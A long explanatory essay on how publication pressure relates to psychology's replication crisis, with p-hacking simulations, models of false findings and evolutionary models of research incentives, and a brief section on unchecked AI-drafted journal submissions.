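# Publish-or-perish pressure, the replication crisis and unchecked AI-drafted submissions to journals

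## How papers are rewarded, what the replication crisis was, and what AI drafting changes

Universities and funders decide whom to hire, promote and support largely by looking at published papers, a practice known as "publish or perish." Researchers face publication pressure when their jobs, promotions, funding or bonuses depend on how many papers they publish and in which journals. Many researchers blame this pressure for the replication crisis, which began in psychology around 2011, when scientists repeated well-known studies and often could not get the same results. A newer complaint is that the same pressure leads people to send journals manuscripts that a language model wrote and nobody has properly checked.

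Whether publication pressure helped cause the replication crisis is a separate question from whether it now leads researchers to submit unchecked AI drafts. Pressure could have distorted how psychologists ran their statistics in 2005 and still have little to do with why someone in 2026 submits a paper without reading its reference list.

### From a study to a published paper

A psychology paper usually starts with a small team. One member, often a doctoral student, collects the data and runs the analysis, and the others comment on drafts, sometimes without opening the data file. This is the only stage at which anyone has the complete record, including the raw data, the analysis code, the measures that yielded no useful results, and the sources behind each citation.

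One author then uploads the manuscript to a journal's website and signs declarations about ethics, authorship and conflicts of interest. Editorial staff check that the files are complete and run software that looks for copied text. Next an editor, usually a working academic, reads the abstract, skims the rest and decides whether to send the paper to reviewers, based mostly on its topic, novelty and obvious quality. A rejection at this stage is called a desk rejection.

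For papers that survive, the editor asks specialists for reports, and two or three typically agree. Journals do not normally pay them. Trueblood, Allison and colleagues (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, trace the custom to the scientific societies of the 18th and 19th centuries, whose members read papers as volunteers. Commercial publishers later copied the practice and saw no reason to pay. A reviewer judges whether the question matters, whether the design could answer it, and whether the conclusions follow from the results as reported. Few reviewers rerun the analysis (often they cannot, because they do not have the data), and few look up every reference. They assume that the authors have already done this checking. This division of labour is sensible as long as the assumption holds, but when it fails, there may be nobody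 later in the process whose job is to catch the errors.

The editor then rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for revisions. After acceptance, a copy editor tidies the language and the format of the references, which doesn't involve checking whether a cited work supports the sentence it follows. Readers can still find errors after publication, and the journal can publish a correction or retract (formally withdraw) the paper.

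Authors seldom abandon a rejected paper. Trueblood and colleagues describe authors who try one prestigious journal after another, or who never write a study up because the results look unpublishable. New reviewers usually do not see the old reports, so they can miss a mistake that an earlier reviewer caught. Authors can also avoid the wait for review by posting a preprint, a paper they make public before peer review.

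### What the pressure consists of

The sociologist Clarence Marsh Case used the phrase "publish or perish" in a journal article in 1928, but counting papers is older than the phrase. In 1830 the mathematician Charles Babbage proposed that the Royal Society publish the number of papers each member had contributed. Trueblood and colleagues write that by the middle of that century, candidates for elected positions in the Society had almost entirely stopped sending narrative accounts of their work and sent publication lists instead. Universities expanded after the Second World War, which left many more academics to assess. Britain went from about 4,000 academics to 200,000 by 2015.

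The widest collection of current promotion rules is in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025), which covers 532 policies for promotion to full professor across 121 countries. After weighting, 92% of the policies included some quantitative measure of research output, and 61% included the number of publications. Qualitative measures, such as a narrative or peer assessment, appeared in 77%. Times Higher Education's *Global South professorial promotions 'rely too much on metrics'*, which reports on the same data, says that 86% of institutions in the Global South mention the number of publications, compared with 40% in the Global North. A criterion's inclusion in a policy does not show how heavily a committee weighs it.

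Academics think promotion and tenure committees weigh publications heavily (tenure is a permanent post). In *Why we publish where we do*, Niles, Schimanski and colleagues (2020) asked 338 faculty members at 55 US and Canadian universities to rate, from 1 to 6, how much their performance reviews valued various factors. Total publications came first with an average of 5.40, publications per year second with 5.29, and the name recognition of the journals third with 4.83. Only about a fifth of the people invited responded, and the survey measured what they believed, not how committees actually decide. But nearly two thirds of the respondents had sat on a promotion or tenure committee, and believing that publications count is enough to make someone feel pressure to publish.

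In psychology, the large number of applicants also leads hiring committees to rely on numbers. Schönbrodt, Gärtner and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Research Assessment I*, a task-force report for the German Psychological Society, write that publication counts and grant money are among the most decisive hiring criteria, and that methodological rigour has so far played a very minor role. A single German professorship can draw more than 100 applications. Springer Nature Communities' *The path to professorship by the numbers and why mentorship matters* describes a search at an American research university, which had 218 applicants for an assistant professorship in social psychology. The committee first counted each applicant's papers in a set of "top journals", with a minimum of, for example, one for graduate students and two for people further along. That left 93 applicants, of whom only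 nine had missed the threshold and were readmitted because of their written statements. The committee read research plans more closely in the second round.

The psychologist who wrote that article also went through the CVs of 112 recent hires at highly ranked US research universities. The median was 16 publications by the year of hire, 7 of them as first author. Fourth-year graduate students, by comparison, averaged nearly four in a study that PsyPost, a psychology news site, described. Whether the bar has been rising is less clear than people on the job market tend to assume:

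- In Canadian cognitive psychology, Pennycook and Thompson (2018) found a correlation of 0.48 between the year of hire and the number of publications, for hires from 2006 to 2016. The American CVs gave only 0.14, too weak to rule out chance.
- A later study of all areas of psychology in Canada, *From it's "It's Hell Out There" to being one of the "Lucky Ones"*, put the average at 20.25 publications for non-teaching hires between 2012 and 2022, with a 24% rise from the first half of that period to the second.
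- The longest series is in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Many Peer-Reviewed Articles Do You Need to Earn Tenure?*, whose author, a former associate dean, had kept hearing that the norm had doubled. In a 2007 study of leading US departments the rate before tenure turned out to be flat, at about 1.58 articles a year whatever the decade. Only when the author repeated the exercise for people with doctorates from 2000 to 2016 did it rise, to 2.43 a year, or 17 papers in seven years instead of 11.

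Within that last group, people with newer doctorates were already ahead before they were hired, and their lead stayed the same afterwards. This looks more like competition for jobs than a change in the standards for people who already have them. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* (2017) counted about 683 psychology doctorates a year at 22 institutions and roughly 36 faculty hires, or 5% as many. Faculty at US land-grant universities (public universities founded with grants of federal land) ranked the criteria for tenure almost identically over a quarter of a century, according to *The enduring pursuit of public science at U.S. land-grant universities*. The review *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* (2018) found studies going back to the 1990s in which evaluators said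 they cared most about quality.

All these counts have two limitations. Author lists have grown longer, so twenty papers today may represent less work per person than twenty did in 1990. The counts also cover only people who succeeded. In a poll of 326 psychology job applicants that the Springer Nature Communities article cites, people with more papers got more interviews, but among those interviewed, the number of papers did not predict who got an offer. Publications seem to work as a threshold, which still gives applicants a strong reason to want another paper.

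### The crisis in psychology

Most psychology experiments produce a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. At that threshold, about one test in twenty gives a significant result when no effect exists, which is called a false positive.

In 1959 Theodore Sterling found that 286 of the 294 articles using significance tests in four psychology journals, or 97%, reported a significant result. Researchers do not guess right that often, so the likelier explanation is publication bias, meaning that researchers are more likely to write up significant results and journals are more likely to accept them. In 1979 Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem" and described the worst case, in which journals are full of the 5% of studies that are false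 positives while the other 95% sit unpublished. Jacob Cohen had shown in 1962 that typical psychology experiments were also too small. Their statistical power, the probability of finding a significant result when the effect is real, was about 50% for medium-sized effects. Psychologists knew about these papers but mostly kept working as they had before.

Two events in 2011 made that harder. The first was an article in a leading psychology journal by Daryl Bem, a respected social psychologist, which presented nine experiments as evidence that people can sense events that have not happened yet. In one, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture before the computer had chosen its position. Few psychologists believed the conclusion, but they were alarmed that Bem had reached it with ordinary methods, because anyone who rejected his result had to wonder about many others.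 Critics' reanalyses and direct replications found no precognition.

Part of the trouble was how much freedom researchers had in collecting, analysing and reporting data. Questionable research practices are choices short of fraud that make a result look stronger than it is, such as leaving out measures that showed no effect. In p-hacking, the best-known kind, a researcher tries several analyses, or several stopping points for data collection, and reports the one that gives a statistically significant result. Researchers can do this without feeling that they are cheating.

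The second event was fraud. In September 2011 Tilburg University suspended Diederik Stapel, a prominent Dutch social psychologist who had invented data for dozens of papers. Stapel gave finished data sets to co-authors, many of them doctoral students. They analysed the data in good faith, and the editors and reviewers trusted it too.

Replication, which means testing a published claim again with new or independent data, had been rare and hard to publish. Researchers now began to work on it together. Early attempts failed to reproduce John Bargh's much-cited finding that people walk more slowly after reading words related to old age. In 2015 a large team led by Brian Nosek published repeats of 100 studies from three leading journals, and a little over a third of the original significant results were significant again. In another collaboration, 186 researchers in 60 laboratories repeated 28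 findings. Journals also began to offer Registered Reports, articles they accept based on the question and methods before the results are known, which removes the reward for a significant p-value.

A recent rise in pressure to publish cannot be the main cause of the replication crisis. Sterling and Cohen described the faults around 1960, the publication rate before tenure in leading US departments was still flat in the mid-2000s, and the 100 studies that Nosek's team repeated date from 2008. The explanation worth testing is that steady, long-standing pressure was the main cause, which remains possible because psychologists in 1959 also needed papers to get ahead.

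### What language models do now

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes new text on request. In 2023 researchers used such programs mainly to polish English or draft a paragraph. By late 2026 a researcher can give one a data file and a question and get back a literature review, working analysis code, tables, figures and a complete article in a journal's format. The model can do all of this alone, as an "agent" that runs its own code and corrects its own errors. An AI-drafted manuscript is one whose text, and sometimes analysis, came largely from a model. The term excludes manuscripts in which a model only corrected the grammar.

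The mistakes in unchecked AI drafts come in polished prose, without the typos and half-finished sentences that show an editor when a human author has hurried. The best-known mistake is the invented reference, a citation to a work that does not exist, often with plausible authors and a real journal's name. Others include a percentage in the text that disagrees with the table, or a methods section that describes a step nobody took.

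Before AI drafting tools, writing a paper required authors to look at at least some of the material, such as the results they were typing up. This didn't guarantee that they checked everything, and authors copied citations from one another's reference lists long before 2022. Now the text can be complete before any author has read it, so someone must decide to check it separately. An unchecked submission is a manuscript sent to a journal before its authors have verified its references, numbers and claims. AI drafting doesn't make this inevitable, since researchers can use the hours saved to check more, and can have a model look up every reference and rerun every analysis.

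Thomas Morgan, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, expects incentives to determine how people behave. In The Scientist's *'Publish or Perish' Selection Pressures Shape Science Publishing*, Morgan argues that crude measures such as paper counts favour scientists who publish as much and as fast as they can, whatever their motives. Journals funded by publication fees also have reason to accept more papers and review them faster. What Morgan calls an "underhanded minority" of researchers now uses AI to speed up production, and the resulting poor papers benefit them until someone exposes the work. This mechanism is plausible, but Morgan does not measure how large the minority is or whether its members are under more pressure than their colleagues.

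### Weak, unchecked and fraudulent papers

People who complain about bad science often confuse three problems with different causes. Bem's experiments are an example of the problem of weak research. He openly reported real data, but his methods could not support his conclusion. Researchers who publish weak papers usually believe their results and may have checked every number twice. Preventing weak research requires larger samples and stricter analysis.

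An unchecked paper may rest on an excellent study, but neither the authors nor anyone else knows whether its references exist or its figures match. Some unchecked papers are entirely correct, by luck or because the tool was good. The fault is closer to negligence than to bad method or deceit, and an author could often fix it with a few hours of checking.

Fraud requires intent. Stapel made up data alone, but Trueblood and colleagues describe paper mills as businesses that fabricate manuscripts on an industrial scale and sell them to people who want their names on a publication. The studies in these manuscripts never took place, and a rule that tells authors to verify their references will not stop someone who knowingly bought the whole article.

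Publication pressure could encourage weak research, careless drafting and the use of paper mills, but evidence of one is not evidence of another. A failed replication usually points to weak research, though it can also result from chance or a difference between the two studies. An invented reference shows that nobody looked it up, but not whether the paper came from a careless author with real data or a paper mill's customer.

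## Simulations of how a false result becomes publishable

Suppose a psychologist tests whether a two-minute breathing exercise improves mood, when in fact it has no effect. The psychologist compares an exercise group with a control group on five outcome measures and runs a significance test on each. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the measures are independent, the chance that none is significant is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%. If the article reports only the significant measure, a reviewer can't tell from it that the psychologist ran more than one test.

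Twenty independent tests would raise the chance of at least one false positive to 64%. But real measures usually overlap. People who report a better mood also tend to report less stress, so testing both raises the chance by less than two independent tests would. The calculation gets harder when a researcher also varies the sample size or the control variables, so methodologists use simulations. A computer draws random numbers for two groups from the same distribution, so any significant difference is a false positive. It then runs the analyses a flexible researcher might try, repeats the process thousands of times, and counts how often at least one analysis gives a p-value below 0.05.

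### Four ordinary choices

The best-known simulation is by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*. They started from an experiment with two groups of 20 and generated 15,000 samples for each scenario.

| What the simulated researcher does | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| A. Tests two related measures and their average | 9.5% |
| B. Tests after 20 people per group and, if that fails, again after 10 more per group | 7.7% |
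| C. Tests with and without gender as a control, or looks for a difference between the sexes | 11.7% |
| D. Runs three conditions and compares any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B together | 14.4% |
| A, B and C together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Each choice alone raises the false-positive rate modestly, and a researcher could defend any of them. Together they allow three measures, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four comparisons of conditions. If these options can be freely combined, there are 72 ways to analyse one experiment. Seventy-two independent tests would produce at least one false positive 98% of the time, but these analyses overlap, so the figure is 61%. A stricter threshold helps less than one might hope, because 21.5% of the samples still gave a p-value below 0.01 when all four choices were available.

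Choice B, adding participants after looking at the results, makes a false positive more likely, though many of the psychologists Simmons and colleagues talked to thought it was close to harmless. The p-value fluctuates as data come in, and a researcher who stops the first time it falls below 0.05 never sees it rise again. Starting with 10 people per group and testing after every additional one, up to 50, gave a significant result 22% of the time.

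In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) extended the exercise to 12 p-hacking strategies and found that some raised the false-positive rate much more than others. Switching between alternative significance tests for the same comparison raised it only to about 7.5%. Choosing among ten unrelated outcome measures raised it to roughly 40%, and trying a dozen rules for excluding outliers (unusually extreme data points) raised it to almost 30%. They also found diminishing returns when strategies were combined. In one sequence, outlier exclusion added 3.5 percentage points to the rate, compared with 10 when they simulated it alone, because earlier steps had already produced false positives in many of the samples where outlier exclusion would have done so.

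The simulations' most awkward finding for reformers is that larger samples rarely protect against p-hacking when no effect exists. With no effect, 5% of tests are significant at any sample size, so a second or third analysis is as likely to produce a significant result with 300 people as with 30. Large samples do help when the effect is real, because the planned test is then likely to succeed and the researcher has no need to try another.

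### The song that made people younger

Simmons and colleagues also produced a false result with real participants. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then asked for their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the Beatles group was younger than the other group (20.1 years against 21.5, p = 0.040). A song cannot change anybody's birth date, so this was certainly a false positive. Yet everything in the short report of the study was true, and the report met the standards of the time.

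Simmons and colleagues then printed the full version. A third group had listened to a children's song, which brought the total to 34 students. The questionnaire had asked about a dozen things, including political orientation, the square root of 100 and how old the students felt. The researchers had analysed the data after every ten or so participants, without deciding in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33. They thought this version would be "all but impossible to publish".

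The article reported two experiments, as psychology articles often do, and readers tend to find a second study reassuring. In the first, students felt older after hearing the children's song. The second used a different song and a different measure (age by birth date), so the researchers had a new set of choices. If such choices produce a false positive 61% of the time, two studies in a row will both produce one 37% of the time. If the researchers had had to repeat the first analysis exactly, the second study would have had a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of getting two would have been about 3%.

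In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, Rubin (2026) disputes the usual description of this problem, arguing that an error rate belongs to a particular hypothesis. If someone runs 20 tests and reports only the thirteenth, the chance of a mistake about the set as a whole is 64%, but the chance of wrongly rejecting the thirteenth null hypothesis (the statement that this one effect is zero) is still 5%. Rubin grants that hiding the other results can bias the broader conclusions people draw. The arithmetic is correct, and it would settle the matter if papers claimed only what their one reported test covers. But psychologists usually report a test as evidence for something wider, such as an effect of music on age, and several other tests would have served them just as well. A reader judging the wider claim therefore needs the error rate for the whole set of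 tests.

### What share of significant findings are true

A false-positive rate gives the chance of a significant result when there is no effect. Someone reading a journal wants the reverse, the chance that an effect is real given that the result is significant. For that the reader also needs to know how many of the hypotheses that researchers test are true in the first place:

share of significant findings that are true = πP / (πP + α(1 − π))

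π is the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true, P is the statistical power, and α is the false-positive rate, normally 0.05. The top line counts the real effects that studies detect, and the bottom line adds the false positives.

Take 1,000 hypotheses of which 100 are true, so that π = 0.1.

| Situation | Real effects detected | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power 0.8, α = 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
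| Power 0.35, α = 0.05 | 35 | 45 | 44% |
| P-hacking: chance of significance 0.6 for real effects, 0.3 for null ones | 60 | 270 | 18% |

An experiment with two groups of 20 has a power of roughly 0.35 for a medium-sized effect, and experiments of about that size were typical in psychology before the crisis. The 0.3 in the last row is close to what Simmons and colleagues got from three of their four choices. The 0.6 is only an illustration.

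The last row also shows why p-hacking can feel productive to the person doing it. The same thousand studies now yield 330 significant results instead of 80, about four times as many for a researcher whose next job depends on publications. Of the 250 extra results, 25 are true, because p-hacking also detects real effects that a small study would otherwise have missed.

Schneck (2023) points out in *Are most published research findings false?* that publication bias works differently from p-hacking. If researchers don't publish their non-significant results, the proportion of false findings among the significant ones stays the same. The harm is that readers can't see how many attempts failed. P-hacking changes that proportion by turning correct negatives into false positives.

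The share of findings that are true depends heavily on π. If half of the thousand hypotheses were true, the p-hacking in the last row would produce 300 true findings and 150 false ones, so 67% of the findings would be true instead of 18%. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, conclude from a more general model that this base rate is the main determinant of how often findings replicate. In the table, low power and unlikely hypotheses push the share of true findings below half even without p-hacking. Publication pressure might still be partly to blame for that, since journals favor surprising results and surprising hypotheses are more often wrong, but it would be acting on which hypotheses researchers test rather than on how they analyze the data.

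### Five small studies or one large one

In 2012 Marjan Bakker, Annette van Dijk and Jelte Wicherts showed why a psychologist who wants a significant result may run small studies with low power instead of one large study. They treated research as a game in which a player has a fixed number of participants and wins by getting a significant result in the expected direction. One kind of player puts all the participants into a single large study. Another splits them among as many as five small studies, stops at the first success and publishes only that study. Bakker and colleagues simulated each player with and without three questionable research practices, which were testing a second outcome measure, adding 10 participants and removing outliers.

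A researcher with 200 participants can run one study with 100 people per group or five studies with 20 per group. If the true effect is small, a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals vary), the large study has about a 29% chance of a significant result in the right direction. Each small study has only about a 9% chance, but the chance that at least one of the five gets such a result is 1 − 0.91^5, or about 38%. With no effect at all, the chance is 2.5% for the large study, because only one direction counts, and 12% for the five small ones. In the simulations, adding questionable research practices pushed the false-positive rate as high as 40%.

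For a medium-sized effect of half a standard deviation, the one large study is more likely than the five small ones to produce at least one significant result. But each small study has a power of roughly 0.35, so running all five produces 1.75 significant results on average, while the large study can produce at most one. A researcher who runs the small studies in turn and stops at the first significant result needs about 103 participants on average, or 66 with questionable practices, and can use the remaining participants for the next project.

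Science as a whole fares worse, because a small study reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large, so a literature of successful small studies exaggerates effects. In the simulation with 20 people per group and a true effect of 0.5, the published estimates were too high by about 0.16 on average, and by 0.33 when the players also used questionable practices. An honest replication would find a disappointingly small effect, even though the effect was real.

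Bakker and colleagues then looked for traces of this strategy in 13 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) covering 281 psychology studies. One pooled 12 studies of whether babies who quickly lose interest in a repeated picture or sound score higher on later intelligence tests. Given their sample sizes, about seven of the 12 should have found a significant link, but 11 did. The two largest studies found the weakest links. Seven of the 13 meta-analyses showed an excess of significant results, stronger effects in smaller studies, or both. These patterns are consistent with the strategy but don't prove that anyone used it, since small studies sometimes find stronger effects for honest reasons, such as tighter control of the conditions.

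### Are most published findings false?

The most famous use of the formula concerns medicine and predates the crisis in psychology. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) wrote it with odds instead of proportions. If R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses in a field, a significant finding is more likely true than false only when power times R exceeds α. Ioannidis then added a bias term, u, for the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as findings, either by reporting selectively or by changing their plans to get a finding. Ioannidis listed career advancement as one source of bias and suggested, without giving data on how many, that many university studies may exist only to give researchers "qualifications for promotion or tenure".

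Ioannidis used these quantities to estimate how often the findings of several kinds of study are true. For a well-run randomised trial with even odds of success, 80% power and a bias of 0.10, the estimate is 85%. It falls to 20% for an exploratory study of disease in a population with the same power, odds of 1 to 10 and a bias of 0.30. In searches through thousands of genes, only about one significant finding in a thousand is true. Ioannidis argued that most published research resembles the weaker designs.

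This conclusion depends on assumed numbers, as critics soon noticed. If the bias in the exploratory study is zero instead of 0.30, its share of true findings rises from 20% to 62%. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, observed that the conclusion presumes the hypotheses were unlikely to be true to begin with, and Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, added that nobody can know such probabilities. Goodman and Greenland (2007) made the most detailed criticism, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*. They called the argument partly circular, because the only designs that ended above 50% were those that Ioannidis had started at 50% or higher. They also objected that the calculations treat all significant results alike, giving a p-value of 0.001 no more weight than one of 0.049, and that even the smallest bias in the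 examples removes much of a study's evidence.

Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that the equations work with any threshold, that many studies had documented bias, and that even without bias, findings from most non-randomised research short of a very large scale would probably have less than a 50% chance of being true. The last point holds for weak studies, but it depends on the odds and power assumed. With odds of 1 to 10, a power of 0.2 and no bias, the formula gives 29%. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, addressed a separate concern, that real effects vary in size and don't divide neatly into true and false. They simulated several distributions of effect sizes and got much the same results as Ioannidis, provided they kept the original assumptions about power, bias and odds.

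Goodman and Greenland have the stronger argument. Ioannidis usefully showed under what conditions most findings would be false, but did not show that a given field meets them. Schneck reached a milder answer using data from psychology. He collected 487,996 test results from 35,515 articles published between 1975 and 2017 and compared the number of p-values just below 0.05 with the number just above. Without any selection, the two should be about equal. Schneck calculated how much p-hacking would produce the surplus below 0.05, and from this estimated that 17.7% of the significant results were false. However, the estimate assumes that p-hacking alone caused the surplus and that half of all the tested hypotheses were true, so it too depends on a value for π that nobody has measured.

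### What the simulated researcher lacks

In all of these simulations, the programmer decides beforehand what the researcher will do. Simmons and colleagues told the computer to try all four choices, so its output could not show how many psychologists do the same. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) criticizes later articles for often citing them as if they had found a high rate of false positives in the literature. Stefan and Schönbrodt believe that p-hacking is still common but say explicitly that they make no claim about how many researchers do it knowingly. Surveys in which many researchers admit to these practices are better evidence on that point. Traces in published p-values also help, and not all of them are alarming. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) searched papers by computer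 and found signs of p-hacking throughout science, but judged its effect weak compared with the real effects under study.

The simulations also leave out the researcher's motive. The same code describes an assistant professor two papers short of tenure and a tenured professor who is sure the theory is right. Simmons and colleagues thought both motives were at work, in themselves as well as in others. They wrote that they had often yielded to the pressure to put together a publishable set of studies, and that this was easy because they were good at convincing themselves that the most publishable analysis was also the most appropriate.

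## Formal models of science under competition for papers

In a model of scientific competition, the modeller decides what earns researchers jobs and prestige, then works out which research habits bring the most reward or spread furthest. In a simulation of p-hacking, by contrast, the programmer chooses the researcher's habits at the start. Nobody in the competition models fakes data, so modellers can use them to test whether competition for papers could lower the quality of research without any dishonesty.

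### Labs that inherit their methods

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) presents the best-known model, which applies Darwin's reasoning to research methods. Labs use different methods, some methods produce more papers, and students carry their mentors' methods into labs of their own. Methods that produce more papers therefore become more common, even if no researcher adopts them for that reason.

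The model has 100 labs. Each has a power, W, which is its chance of detecting a real effect, and a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid false positives. Careful work is slow, so in each round a lab starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e)

and its false-positive rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

All labs begin with a power W of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which makes the false-positive rate α the conventional 0.05. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals accept every positive result and no negative ones, so the chance that a study leads to a paper is 0.1W + 0.9α.

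Power here depends on more than sample size, because p-hacking also helps a small study detect real effects. A lab that keeps its power but lowers its effort is therefore doing something close to p-hacking, although its researchers may sincerely believe this is the right way to analyse data.

With power fixed at 0.8, the equations give these results for three levels of effort:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study each round | False-positive rate | Chance that a study leads to a paper | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
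|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.63 | 5% | 12.5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 26% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 68% | 68 | 88% |

A lab at the lowest effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as one at the starting level. Working faster accounts for only a factor of 1.6. The remaining factor of 5.4 comes from false positives, which careless methods produce in large numbers and journals accept as readily as true findings.

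After each round, the computer draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the lab with the highest accumulated rewards, mostly from papers, founds a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's traits, with an occasional small random change. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times, for a million rounds each, and averaged the results.

"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) first let labs' statistical power change while holding their effort constant, and the labs evolved until every study came out positive. No real field would tolerate that, and institutions can at least check some aspects of power, such as sample size. The paper therefore also fixed power at 0.8 and let effort change. Effort fell, output rose, and false findings filled the literature.

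Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this in real research, using 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences that covered papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it did not improve in the half century after Cohen's warning about low power. This is what one would expect if low power helps careers, but also if researchers had never understood power. Smaldino and McElreath reply that the two explanations overlap, because a misunderstanding that makes positive results more likely helps the people who hold it get jobs.

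### Replication as a deterrent

Replication puts labs with many false positives at risk of exposure, but it did not stop effort from declining in Smaldino and McElreath's model, even under favourable conditions. Journals published every replication, and each counted half as much as a new finding. A lab whose finding held up got a 10% bonus, and a lab whose finding failed lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort fell more slowly when labs had to spend a quarter or half of their studies on replications, but it still reached its minimum.

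They explained this with a simpler version of the model that had equal numbers of careful and careless labs and no evolution. Once replication was common, careful labs could score higher on average, but the few careless labs that escaped exposure by luck had the highest scores. In the full model, the highest-scoring of ten labs founds the next one, so a lucky careless lab tends to be chosen even when careless labs score lower on average.

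More than six years later, *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reported an independent replication. The programmer worked from the published description, used a different programming language, and did not look at the original code until the new program was finished. Smaldino and McElreath joined later to discuss the results. Four of the five sets of results matched, two of them to within 1% in their final values.

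The exception was the run in which labs could evolve to replicate more or less often. Each lab inherits a replication rate, the chance that its next study will be a replication. In the original, the average rate rose from 1% to about 8%. In the re-run, it rose to nearly 100% over about 730,000 rounds and then fell. Because of a bug, the original program used the starting rate of 1% instead of the lab's own rate whenever a lab chose between a new hypothesis and a replication. The inherited rates could drift, but they had no effect on what labs did or how well they fared, and only about 1% of studies were replications.

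The corrected result makes sense given the rewards. A careful lab's new study leads to a paper only 12.5% of the time, while a replication always leads to one that counts half as much, so at first replicating brings about four times the reward, ignoring penalties. Labs then evolve to replicate carelessly. Once effort is so low that most new studies come out positive, new findings bring more reward again. The false-positive rate ended at 0.67, close to the original value, so the conclusion that replication does not stop the decline still stands. The runs that fixed replication at 25% and 50% were among those that matched. Kohrt and colleagues also corrected two misprints in the simpler version, where the careful and careless labs had efforts of 75 and 15, not 0.75 and 0.15. They doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the bug.

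### The best study for a career

Low-quality research can also win without any inheritance. Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, asked what a single rational researcher would do with limited resources. The researcher can afford 2,000 observations, and setting up a study costs as much as 20 of them. Exploratory studies look for something new, and journals publish them only if the result is significant. Confirmatory studies are large tests of earlier findings, which journals may publish either way. The researcher decides what share of resources, θ, to spend on exploratory studies and how large a sample, S, to use in each. The number of exploratory papers is then

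N_E = θT / (k + 2S) × (1 − m/S) × [fW + α(1 − f)]

Here T is the total resources and k the set-up cost, so the first part is the number of studies the researcher can afford. The second reflects editors' preference for larger samples, with a higher m for stricter editors. The third is the chance of a significant result when a proportion f of the hypotheses are true. The value of all this to a career is

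V = γN_E + 1 − e^(−φ(N_E + N_C))

where N_C is the number of confirmatory papers, γ is the bonus for novelty, and φ sets how quickly additional papers stop mattering.

With a large bonus for novelty, the researcher does best by putting almost all resources into small exploratory studies with a power of only 10% to 40%. About half of the published conclusions are then wrong. Such small studies help the researcher's career because of false positives. Suppose one hypothesis in five is true. A study with 20% power then gives a significant result 8% of the time, and half of those results are false. A study with 80% power gives a significant result 20% of the time. Raising power from 20% to 80% takes about six times as many participants but gives only two and a half times as many significant results. Higginson and Munafò calculated that if false positives didn't help a career, the best sample size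 would be four times as large.

Their model also suggests that counting papers is not the worst way to judge researchers, because science did better when each additional paper kept its value and novelty earned a smaller bonus. Hiring committees and assessment exercises that look only at a researcher's few best papers (Britain's asked for four at the time) can do more harm if "best" means most surprising. A committee could therefore stop counting papers altogether and still encourage small, unreliable studies.

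Higginson and Munafò note that their model's error rate is close to what replication projects found. This is weak support for the model, because they assumed that only 20% or 30% of exploratory hypotheses are true, and a higher proportion would have produced fewer false findings.

### Racing to publish first

Researchers also have reason to stop collecting data early if someone else might publish the same finding first. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, built an evolutionary model in which scientists copy the sample sizes of successful colleagues. A larger sample gives more statistical power but takes longer to collect, giving competitors more time to finish first. When rewards went mainly to whoever published first, sample sizes shrank over generations, and stronger competition shrank them further.

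Two changes reduced the harm. One was scoop protection, a policy at eLife and the PLOS journals of accepting a paper even if another team has just published the same finding. The other was a higher start-up cost for each study, which falls hardest on people who run many small studies. Tiokhin and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports could help in this way, because planning and reviewing a study in advance takes time. By the same logic, faster journal decisions could do harm.

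Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, had already tested the basic trade-off on 260 students. Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles, uncovered them one at a time to reveal yellow or blue, and guessed which colour was more common. A correct guess earned a point and a wrong one lost a point. In the competitive version, a student who guessed after a rival had guessed correctly scored nothing.

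If a student is right with probability p, guessing first is worth 2p − 1 points on average. Guessing after a rival who is right with probability q is worth (1 − q)(2p − 1). If a student has uncovered seven tiles and six are yellow, yellow is the majority colour with 88% probability, so guessing first is worth 0.76 points. Uncovering all 25 tiles would make the student certain of the answer, but if a rival with 90% accuracy has guessed by then, the student's guess is worth only 0.1 points.

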